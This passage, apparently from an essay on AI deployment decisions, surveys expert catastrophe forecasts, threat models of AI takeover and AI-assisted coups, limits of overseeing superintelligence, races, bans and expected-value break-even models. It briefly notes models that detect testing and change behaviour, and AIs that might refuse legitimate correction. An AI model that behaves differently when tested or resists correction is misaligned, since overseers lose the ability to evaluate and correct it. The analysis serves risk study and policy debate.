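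O'Donovan and colleagues offer the 3 percent as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. But the figure measures what researchers have on their minds, not how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone may still worry most about the fake news they see every day. The answers are also more than two years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. People with very different estimates of the danger could share that policy view.

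Forecasting panels produce probabilities for more exactly defined events. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. Respondents considered a world of slow progress, where AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a world of rapid progress, where by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

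| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts suggest that the experts attribute most of the danger to highly capable systems. But the gap between the rows compares two whole worlds, and the one with rapid progress may also have fiercer competition and less prepared governments, so the gap doesn't measure the marginal risk of deploying any particular system. The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, and the public 35 percent.

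Saeri and colleagues got much higher figures for catastrophe. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, though each gave probabilities only for risks within their expertise. On average, they put the probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 21 percent from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17 percent from misalignment, if governments and companies carried on as usual. With practical, cost-effective precautions, those figures fell to 12 and 9 percent.

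The forecasting panel's 1 percent for 2030 and these numbers don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups were judging different events. The panel's threshold, 10 percent of the world's population, is about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused at least one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. An expected-value calculation has to pair each group's probability with a value that fits the same threshold. Multiplying the 21 percent by the loss from human extinction, for example, would be a serious error.

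Estimates depend on who is asked as much as on how the outcome is defined. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 attendees answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Their median was 25 percent, with answers from 5 to 95. The question covers every cause, including nuclear war, and most of the guests had already chosen to work on such dangers. One critic wrote that the organisers had drawn them from a cluster that represents perhaps 30 percent of thinking in the field. Before a public event on AI and extinction, a Harvard audience gave an average of 50.5 percent in reply to a question adapted from the 2023 survey, but people who go to such an event are probably more worried than most.

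Experts disagree widely even within one panel. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the middle 90 percent of estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 percent, excluding seven people who answered zero, according to a comment on the summit survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all questions about AI, roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Surveying more experts would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't show which experts are right.

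Individual researchers sometimes give much higher numbers in public. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) traces the uproar to his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an estimate of about 50 percent, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Klainerman also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

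Averaging these estimates makes little sense. Irving and Hubinger may not disagree, because only one of them gave a deadline. Williams was describing a world without new restraints, so his figure is a poor guide to the risk if governments act. Amodei once put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, but he was combining failures of the AI itself with misconduct by people, companies and countries. Other warnings contain no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control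 them, though one signatory could have taken "a real risk" to mean 2 percent and another 60 percent.

Survey figures can seem more certain once they are used in a model. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that a country that races to build superintelligence runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They cite a typical estimate of 5 percent for extinction, surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave very bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, and an older result of 31 percent for bad or extremely bad outcomes. Fifteen percent is a reasonable guess given these figures, but it isn't calculated from them, and a reader who sees only the model could easily mistake it for a measurement.

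### The missing estimate

None of these sources estimates the probability that the people in control of a powerful AI will use it to seize and keep power. The forecasting panel's catastrophe question counts deaths, so a bloodless coup would not qualify. Questions about extinction or disempowerment are ambiguous, because respondents would disagree about whether a permanent dictatorship, which leaves a few humans with plenty of power, counts as the disempowerment of humanity. O'Donovan and colleagues defined their "malicious use" category as deliberate harm by members of the public or criminals. Their closest category for misuse by people in power is the concentration of power, which 3.9 percent of researchers named as their greatest worry.

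The closest estimate comes from the Delphi study, whose experts gave "power centralization" an 18 percent chance of catastrophic results by late 2030, or 11 percent with precautions. But their definition also covers unfair sharing of AI's benefits, so the figure mixes abuse with capture by narrow interests, which had values of −200 and +20 respectively in the minister's table. The severity scale is also a problem because it puts permanent authoritarian rule on the same level as a million deaths, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that more than 100 million deaths might be a closer match.

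The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about democracy in the world's ten largest economies, of which the Economist Intelligence Unit currently classes only China and Russia as authoritarian. The median expert expects that number to stay about the same until 2040, but gives a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight will become authoritarian if AI progress is rapid. That is striking, since those eight include the United States, Germany and Japan. The forecast doesn't cover how long those regimes would last or how much AI would contribute to their rise.

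In the summit survey, 43 of the 59 specialists who responded wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to take over. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. They were judging where extra work would do the most good, so their answers don't imply that they consider human takeover more likely.

A decision-maker still has to assign this outcome a probability. If the minister had left out abuse for lack of data and added its 10 percent to "works as designed", the expected value of deploying would have risen from −5 to +25.

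### How well does oversight work?

Laws, regulators and company rules are supposed to prevent these outcomes, so the probabilities depend on how well they work. The Delphi experts expected precautions to help with all 24 risks but still leave each with at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. One expert thought power centralization would persist because the companies that develop AI are often in the best position to gain from it.

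In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Tony Rost compares six existing or possible ways for institutions to oversee AI. The US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices does well, because its reviewers can check the evidence for a device and the agency can recall it if it fails. Courts that use software to predict reoffending have more trouble, because the vendor can keep its method secret, but a law requiring disclosure would largely solve that. Rost argues that frontier AI is governed in practice by the companies' voluntary commitments, and that these are the weakest of the six designs. Full disclosure wouldn't be enough for frontier AI, because recent models can detect testing and change their behaviour.

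Rost made all the ratings alone and admits that six cases can't explain the pattern. Oversight might weaken because the systems are more capable than their overseers, or the rules for frontier AI might be weak because companies chose to make them voluntary. The cause matters for deployment because a legislature can strengthen weak rules, but if the gap in ability is the problem, each more capable system will be harder to oversee.

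A companion paper takes that gap to its limit. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines giving a superintelligent system a limited public role, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the role, and must renew it regularly. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. This is close to an intended design, with neither misalignment nor abuse, and yet it has structural failures on four of Rost's six tests:

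- **Legitimacy.** The people a decision binds should be able to assess the reasons for it. They couldn't if the system's reasoning were beyond human understanding.
- **Non-domination.** Nobody should have unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives, even if they never use it. People who can't tell when the system is acting arbitrarily can't effectively challenge it.
- **Subsidiarity.** Decisions should stay at the lowest level that can handle them. A system that outperforms every human institution creates constant pressure to widen its role.
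- **Resilience.** A failure should stay contained. One central authority lacks the variety and backups of many separate institutions.

Rost thinks that better institutions could deal with the problems of subsidiarity and resilience, but that legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory. Accountability is also in doubt, as is corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction and shutdown. A central bank can be fairly secretive and still be accountable, because legislators can question its governor and choose a different one next time. With a superintelligent system, these checks would all depend on overseers who couldn't judge its performance, so they would tend to fail together. A corrigible superintelligence would also have to accept limits it could escape.

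This is a conceptual argument, and its conclusion depends heavily on the premise that humans couldn't follow the system's reasoning. Rost treats every test as necessary, though he grants that existing institutions don't fully pass all six. Demsetz would compare the system with the human governments of the day on the same tests. Rost acknowledges that several superintelligent systems that checked one another might do better than one. A system could fail the test of non-domination and still govern well for centuries, but people would then be relying on its good will, which Hume warned against.

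### Overlapping risks and conflicting safeguards

The separate risks can't simply be added up to get the total chance of catastrophe. In the Delphi study, each of the 24 risks has at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with precautions, so the sum would be at least 120 percent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) says that nobody should combine the figures into one, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 percent. If they overlapped as much as possible, so that a single disaster usually counted under many headings, the chance could be as low as 12 percent, the highest figure for any one risk. The survey gives no way to choose between these totals.

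Some of the overlap comes from the definitions. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". For two outcomes A and B, the correct rule is:

Probability of A or B = probability of A + probability of B − probability of both

The outcomes may also share a cause. A developer racing a competitor may skimp on tests for misalignment, security against theft and checks on its own executives, all at the same time. The dangers then tend to occur together. If the probability of each danger stays the same, this correlation makes it more likely that nothing goes wrong, but also more likely that several things go wrong at once, when people are least able to cope.

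An outcome distribution avoids double counting if every possible history appears on exactly one line. The simplest way to achieve this is to sort histories by how they end, as Sienicki and Sienicki do, while making sure the endings don't overlap. Suppose generals seize power with the help of an AI system, and the system later escapes their control for good. That history counts once, as a permanent loss of human control. If the generals keep control of the system, the history counts as abuse.

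A safeguard against one outcome can make another more likely. Suppose a government worried about terrorists lets only one closely guarded laboratory run the most capable models. Misuse becomes harder, but whoever controls the laboratory gains an advantage nobody else can match. One respondent to the summit survey expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, and thought the danger of an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those agencies. An authority that enforced a worldwide ban on advanced AI could similarly abuse its powers.

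Suppose, using invented numbers, that wide access carries a 4 percent chance of a misuse disaster worth −300 and a 1 percent chance of a lasting dictatorship worth −1,000. Under central control, those chances are 1 percent and 3 percent. If the two outcomes don't overlap, central control lowers the total chance of disaster from 5 percent to 4. But it raises the expected loss from 22 to 33, because most of the remaining risk is of dictatorship, the worse outcome. If central control raised the chance of dictatorship to only 1.5 percent, the expected loss would be 18, and central control would be better than wide access.

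Obedience involves a similar trade-off. An AI system that does whatever its controllers say is less likely to take over, but more useful to people plotting a coup. Training it to refuse illegal orders makes it less useful to them, but it may also refuse a legitimate correction that it mistakes for an illegal order. Some measures could reduce both dangers. For instance, a company could make it impossible for any one person to change a model's instructions secretly, and let outside inspectors see how staff use the model. This would make it harder for executives to use the model in a coup, and the inspectors would be more likely to notice if the model itself began to misbehave.

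## What would happen if the AI were not deployed?

The minister's table listed only slow improvement and a preventable disaster as possible results of not deploying the AI. A fuller list would also include what rivals might do and how a ban might go wrong.

### Surgery for a fatal illness

If the AI were not deployed, people would keep dying as they do now, at about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom compares this situation to that of a heart patient who can expect to live several more months without an operation. The patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it rises gradually and adds up. Whether to operate now depends on things like the patient's attitude to risk and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon become available. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could say the same of a world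 where nobody builds it.

Bostrom is right that not deploying superintelligence isn't safe. But deploying it wouldn't save all of the 170,000 people who now die each day. Even if it cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, as he assumes, about 16,000 people a day would still die in a population of eight billion. Death rates would also take time to fall. Bostrom doubts that systems slightly short of human-level generality would cut them quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. A superintelligence might design drugs much faster, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver them. And children still die of malaria and diarrhoea, which doctors already know how to treat, because the treatment doesn't reach them.

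Safer tools might prevent many of the other deaths. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could come from less capable AI, from specialised uses of a very capable system that nobody fully deploys, or from medical research without AI. He imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Humanity could then wait 50 years for a safer launch, with fewer deaths than ten years at the present mortality rate would bring. The first five years would count in full, and the other 45, at a tenth of the present rate, would add the equivalent of four and a half. A reliable prospect of the treatment raises life expectancy even before the treatment exists.

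He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is decades away, but he doesn't estimate its probability. His basic comparison gives people 40 more years without superintelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance of treatments that would give the average person 140 more years. The average without superintelligence then rises to 60 years, which is still far below 1,400, so it hardly affects a choice between launching now and never launching. The chance of such treatments matters much more to someone considering a delay, because more of the people alive today would survive to benefit from a later launch.

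The death toll matters even less for most of the releases that companies consider. A company with a new model should compare it with the model its customers already use. If the old model can do most of the same medical research, the company should count only the additional lives that the new one would save.

The analogy also leaves out what a failed operation would do to other people. A patient who dies in surgery may have children who live on, but a failed launch of superintelligence could kill the children too. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive, and mostly their well-being rather than their preferences. Haggstrom wants future generations to exist and do well, but the calculation leaves this wish out. Bostrom does consider people who care about their relatives. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's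 sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, and he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. Wishes about people not yet born don't cancel out this way, because those people have no wishes yet to offset them.

On the impersonal view, humanity can continue without the new AI because new people are born as others die. The risk of not deploying it is that something else destroys humanity. Bostrom expects that risk to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. To use invented figures, if these other dangers had a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, the total risk over a century would be about 9.5 percent. A superintelligence that had a 5 percent risk of causing extinction at launch, but then cut the other dangers to 0.02 percent a year, would lower the total to about 6.9 percent. But if the other dangers were only 0.02 percent a year to begin with, the total without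 a launch would be about 2 percent, and launching would more than double it.

Stopping also leaves existing AI in place. Bostrom worries that systems close to human-level generality could help people make bioweapons, destabilise politics or start a major war. If death rates change suddenly around that time, he thinks they are more likely to rise than fall. Stopping at that level might leave the world with many of the dangers of AI but without a system capable enough to help control them. Stopping at a lower level would reduce this problem.

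### What if a rival deploys instead?

In the minister's table, not deploying was worth +5, which assumed that nobody else would deploy either. A single company can't assume that. Suppose that if it holds back, there is an 80 percent chance that a rival deploys a similar system with weaker safeguards, and that the rival's deployment is worth −20. These numbers are invented too. With a 20 percent chance that nobody deploys:

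Expected value of holding back = 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 5 = −15

Deploying is worth −5 and the company values holding back at −15, so deploying looks better to the company by 10. A coalition able to stop every developer should hold back, because the outcome if no one deploys is worth +5. The company should also hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below 40 percent. At 40 percent, holding back and deploying are both worth −5.

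Marginal risk, the risk that deployment adds, explains the company's answer. By the formula for the minister's table, a system worth −20 has a catastrophe risk of about 6.4 percent. If the company holds back, the overall risk is 80 percent of that, or about 5.1 percent. If it deploys and the rival gives up, the risk is 5 percent. The marginal risk of deploying is therefore slightly below zero, even though the system is dangerous.

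That result depends on the rival giving up. AI companies often release competing products within weeks of each other, and a company that loses some customers may work faster to win them back. If the rival were still 80 percent likely to deploy, and the two systems could fail independently, the overall risk would be about 9.8 percent. The company's deployment would have added nearly five percentage points. The value of −5 for deploying would also be wrong, because it includes no harm from the rival's system. A company that defends a release by pointing to its competitors therefore needs evidence that they would otherwise deploy and that its own release would stop them.

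A careful developer might also lower the risk by influencing its rivals. Amodei says Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. Other companies can copy the safety methods it publishes, and they compete with it for staff. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he admits that a company in the lead has more of this influence, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's marginal effect is the safety benefit minus the harm from this acceleration, and his examples don't measure that harm.

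The argument from replacement is self-defeating when every developer uses it. Suppose two companies each value their own system at −5 and the other's at −20. Each thinks the other is 80 percent likely to deploy, so both deploy, and both forecasts come true. If each had put the chance below 40 percent, both would have held back, and the outcome would have been worth +5. Both calculated correctly, but at least one was wrong about whose system was safer. More competitors make the problem worse. If five rivals each have an independent 20 percent chance of deploying, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study when developers can avoid this outcome.

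The argument also lowers standards as more companies use it. If not deploying is worth −15, a company can justify any deployment worth more than that. If the rival's system were worth −100, not deploying would be worth −79, and the company could justify a system with a catastrophe risk of almost 12 percent. Its rival could then cite that system as a reason to deploy something even worse.

Holding back alone can still be useful if the company has a lead, because it could use the lead to take extra precautions and deploy before anyone catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But whichever company is leading is only a few months ahead. Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a little extra time can help even if every possible technology will eventually arrive,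 because defences may be ready before the weapons they are meant to stop. A company that holds back could use the time to work on such defences, which would make holding back worth more than −15 in the numerical example.

### What could go wrong with a ban

If companies can't stop one another, governments might stop them all by treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares propose one that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. They think superintelligence would almost certainly doom humanity, so they would consider almost any result of a ban an improvement. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent has to look more closely at the harm a ban could do.

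The same 2019 article gives a reason to want strong controls on technology and also shows how frightening they could be. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop small groups, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.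 Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

He illustrates it by imagining that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make, so that anyone could cause an explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government that learned of this might ban research in nuclear physics. But the physicists it shut out would wonder why, some would work out the answer, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. A ban on research into AI algorithms could fail to contain knowledge in the same way.

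To stop individuals from using such a weapon, states might need to watch everybody. In what Bostrom calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. If it cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global economic output. He acknowledges that despots could use such a system to prevent rebellions. Similarly, if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

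A ban on the largest AI systems probably wouldn't require monitoring individuals at first. Developers train these systems in big data centres, which inspectors can find much more easily than a weapon made in someone's kitchen. States already restrict nuclear materials without monitoring every citizen. A treaty on data centres would mainly require governments to cooperate, which is already difficult. But Bostrom warns in his 2026 paper that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, until ordinary computers could run dangerous models. Enforcement would then require monitoring individuals. This gives Yudkowsky and Soares a reason to include algorithms in their treaty, but research that needs only a few people and a whiteboard is the hardest thing to police without intrusive surveillance.

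The 2026 paper lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In many of them, dangerous work continues elsewhere. Developers may move to countries with looser rules, or governments that sign a treaty may cheat. A national security exemption could shift research into the armed forces, where outsiders see less of it and plotters may find it easier to use AI in a coup. If chips and algorithms improve while the training of new models is paused, capabilities could jump when the pause ends, and people would have no experience of living with intermediate systems. A pause might also come too early to be useful and make people unwilling to try again when one would help.

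The delay might also never end. Each time the launch date arrives, officials may decide to wait a little longer, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer putting off getting into cold water. This could happen even without weakness of will, if the people in charge are always healthy enough to expect several more decades of life. He thinks competition would probably prevent an endless delay unless one dominant developer or an international body controlled the timing.

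These dangers belong in the coalition's sum, where the +5 assumed a ban that works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ban has a 20 percent chance of driving development into a secret programme worth −60, and a 5 percent chance of leading to a tyranny worth −200. Then:

Expected value of the ban = 0.75 × 5 + 0.2 × (−60) + 0.05 × (−200) ≈ −18

Deploying, with a value of −5, would be the better option for the coalition. If the two chances were 5 percent and 1 percent, the ban would have a value of about −0.3 and would be the better option despite its flaws.

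Supporters of a halt can answer much of the list. Cheating and relocation are ways a ban can fail to stop development, but a partly effective ban may still be safer than none if secret programmes are smaller and slower than open ones. Secret programmes might also be less careful, so the net effect on safety has to be estimated. The fear of tyranny applies to deployment too, because the High-tech Panopticon runs on AI, and capable systems would make it cheaper even if more advanced ones were banned.

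Supporters also argue that too much caution, unlike extinction, can be corrected later. A commenter quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* says that a world that is too cautious would have "a thousand years to correct that" and is unlikely to remain without advanced AI forever. This is persuasive on the impersonal view, provided that humanity survives the wait, but less so for people who would die during those thousand years. The argument also doesn't cover a ban whose enforcers become a lasting dictatorship, which may be impossible to correct.

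### If authoritarian states build it first

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Two months earlier, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or put AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. This is the argument from replacement applied to countries instead of companies, with a worse replacement.

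The decision depends heavily on how much worse a deployment by someone else would be. Suppose a democratic government can stop every developer in its own territory but none abroad. If a foreign deployment would be worth −20, the government should prevent deployment at home as long as the chance of a foreign one is below 40 percent. If the foreign developer is a dictatorship that would use the system to dominate other countries, and its deployment would be worth −60, the threshold drops to about 15 percent.

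This is a serious objection to a halt by democracies alone, but a treaty that included authoritarian states and that inspectors could verify would largely answer it. The disagreement is then about whether such a treaty is possible. Amodei wants democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones and to take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously. He also prefers slowing down to stopping. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His objection to a halt assumes that AI built in a democracy would stay under democratic control, but a democracy's own government could produce the outcome he fears by using AI to disable its opponents.

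### Is the present level of AI a good place to stop?

Some people may prefer a world without more advanced AI simply because it is the world they know. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call an irrational preference of this kind status quo bias. They cite a study that asked two groups of electricity customers in California to choose between combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60 percent preferred their current service, and only 6 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58 percent preferred their current service, and 6 percent preferred the more reliable one.

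Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to anything that can vary by degrees. If someone thinks more of it would be bad, the test is to ask whether less of it would be good. A person who answers no has to explain why the present amount happens to be best. There are usually many possible amounts, and very few can be better than the amounts on either side. Bostrom and Ord devised the test for proposals to increase human intelligence, which some critics opposed even though they wouldn't want to reduce intelligence.

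An opponent of more capable AI should therefore say whether the world would be better off with less capable AI than it has now. Some opponents would gladly switch off the latest models, so their position is consistent. Others like today's models and need a reason to stop at the current level. One possible reason is that benefits grow steadily with capability, but the danger stays small until systems can outwit the people overseeing them. The best level of capability may then be just below that point, but these opponents would still need evidence that today's models are near it.

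Bostrom and Ord accept an argument from risk like this one only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains, so the two sums still have to be compared. They also say that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie within a wide interval than a narrow one. Superintelligence would be a very large change, so the test is a weaker objection to opposing it than to opposing a slightly better chatbot.

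A second version of the test begins with a poison in the water supply that slightly damages everyone's brain. Scientists offset the damage with a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were originally. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, so Bostrom and Ord conclude there is a strong case for the treatment even without the poison. The reasoning works less well for AI. Suppose a fault slowed all the world's computers, and developers compensated with a more powerful model that, on the slower computers, performed only as well as today's. If the fault were about to clear, an opponent of more capable AI could sensibly want to limit the model before it reached full strength, which seems much less absurd than poisoning the water.

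Supporters of rapid development can have status quo bias too. Bostrom and Ord point out that "status quo" can mean the present level of something or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. A halt would keep AI capabilities at their present level, but companies will go on raising them if nobody intervenes. Someone who opposes slowing down should therefore say whether an even faster pace would be better. If not, they have to explain why competition between companies has produced the right speed.

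### Matching the alternative to the decision-maker

The table groups the invented examples by who is deciding. It also includes a 30 percent chance that a foreign rival deploys if one state holds back. Deploying is worth −5 in every case, assuming that it displaces any rival.

| Who decides | What may happen if they hold back | Value of holding back | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 80% chance that a rival deploys, worth −20 | −15 | Deploy |
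| One state | 30% chance that a foreign rival deploys, worth −20 | −2.5 | Hold back |
| One state | 30% chance that a dictatorship deploys, worth −60 | −14.5 | Deploy |
| All states together | A ban with a small chance of failure or abuse | −0.3 | Hold back |
| All states together | A ban with a large chance of failure or abuse | −18 | Deploy |

Decision-makers can go wrong by comparing deployment with an alternative that only someone else could choose. A legislature that accepts a company's argument that domestic competitors would deploy a similar system anyway forgets that it can regulate those competitors too. A campaigner who tells one company to compare its system with a world free of advanced AI is describing an outcome that the company can't choose.

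A company can also help create a better alternative. Amodei's plan does this in three steps. First, Anthropic commits on its own to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. A company that would hold back if its rivals did can say so publicly and support a law that binds them all. If it deploys only because of its rivals, it should want such a law, since by its own figures +5 is better than −5. If it opposes the law, it needs a different argument, such as that the law wouldn't work or that its system is worth deploying even if its rivals held back.

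## How much catastrophic risk do expected-value models accept?

The values in those examples, such as −5 and −20, are invented. Several published models instead start from measurable quantities, such as death rates and incomes, and calculate the break-even risk of catastrophe. Their results range from below 2 percent to 97 percent. Two modellers could agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about deploying it because they value success differently.

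### Where 97 percent comes from

The highest figure comes from Bostrom's go/no-go model, in which launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the probability that it kills everyone, x, is below about 97.1 percent. The model assumes that people can expect 1,400 years of life after a successful launch and 40 without a launch. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which requires a chance of success, 1 − x, above about 2.9 percent.

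In rich countries, about 0.07 percent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. Someone who faced that risk every year, without ever ageing, would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, which gives the figure of roughly 1,400. By the same calculation, an average of 40 more years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5 percent a year.

Bostrom writes m₀ for the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ for the rate after a successful launch. His quality weights for a year of life are q₀ without superintelligence and q₁ with it. Quality-adjusted life expectancy is then q₀/m₀ without a launch and (1 − x)q₁/m₁ with one. Launching is better if:

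x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

With equal quality weights, this again gives a break-even risk of 97.1 percent. The figure rises to 98.6 percent if life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and to 99.7 percent if it is ten times as good. Quality makes little difference here because the extra length of life alone already brings the break-even risk close to 100 percent.

Quality of life affects the break-even risk much more if superintelligence doesn't cure ageing. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years of life instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33 percent with equal quality, 67 percent if life became twice as good, and 93 percent if it became ten times as good. The 97 percent figure therefore depends as much on the forecast that superintelligence will cure ageing as on any principle about risk.

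### Distant years and extra years

The simple model gives a year of life in the 2800s the same weight as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about things the further off they are, using a discount rate of 3 percent a year as his middle case. This rate doesn't include the chance of dying before the good years arrive, which the death rates already cover.

In the formula, a 3 percent discount rate works like an extra 3 percent chance of dying each year. The value of not launching falls from 40 years to 1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.03), or about 18, and the value of a successful launch falls from 1,400 years to 1 ÷ (0.0007 + 0.03), or about 33. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as not launching, so the break-even risk falls to 44 percent.

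People may also care less about extra years once they already have many. Following estimates from health economics, Bostrom makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as a life of 40 years, instead of 35 times. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between death and a doubled lifespan but would accept a 40 percent chance of death for the same gain, though many people are probably more cautious than that.

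Bostrom mainly uses these adjustments to find the best launch date. Applied to the choice between launching now and never launching, they give the following results:

| Assumptions | Break-even risk of universal death |
|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 93% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 3% discount rate, life after success twice as good | 72% |
| All three adjustments | 61% |

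Discounting has by far the largest effect because most of the benefit is centuries away. Every figure is still far above the chance of killing everyone that most people would call acceptable.

### When the benefit is money

Models in which AI mainly makes people richer are usually much more cautious. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as:

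yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent annual risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the loss would be 12 percent and society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

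As people get richer, they value extra money less and staying alive more. Society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent.

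The answers differ so much because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. For γ = 2, Jones's formula for well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Life today scores 6, and the score approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. Greater wealth can therefore improve life by at most a sixth, so it makes little sense to take a large risk of losing that life.

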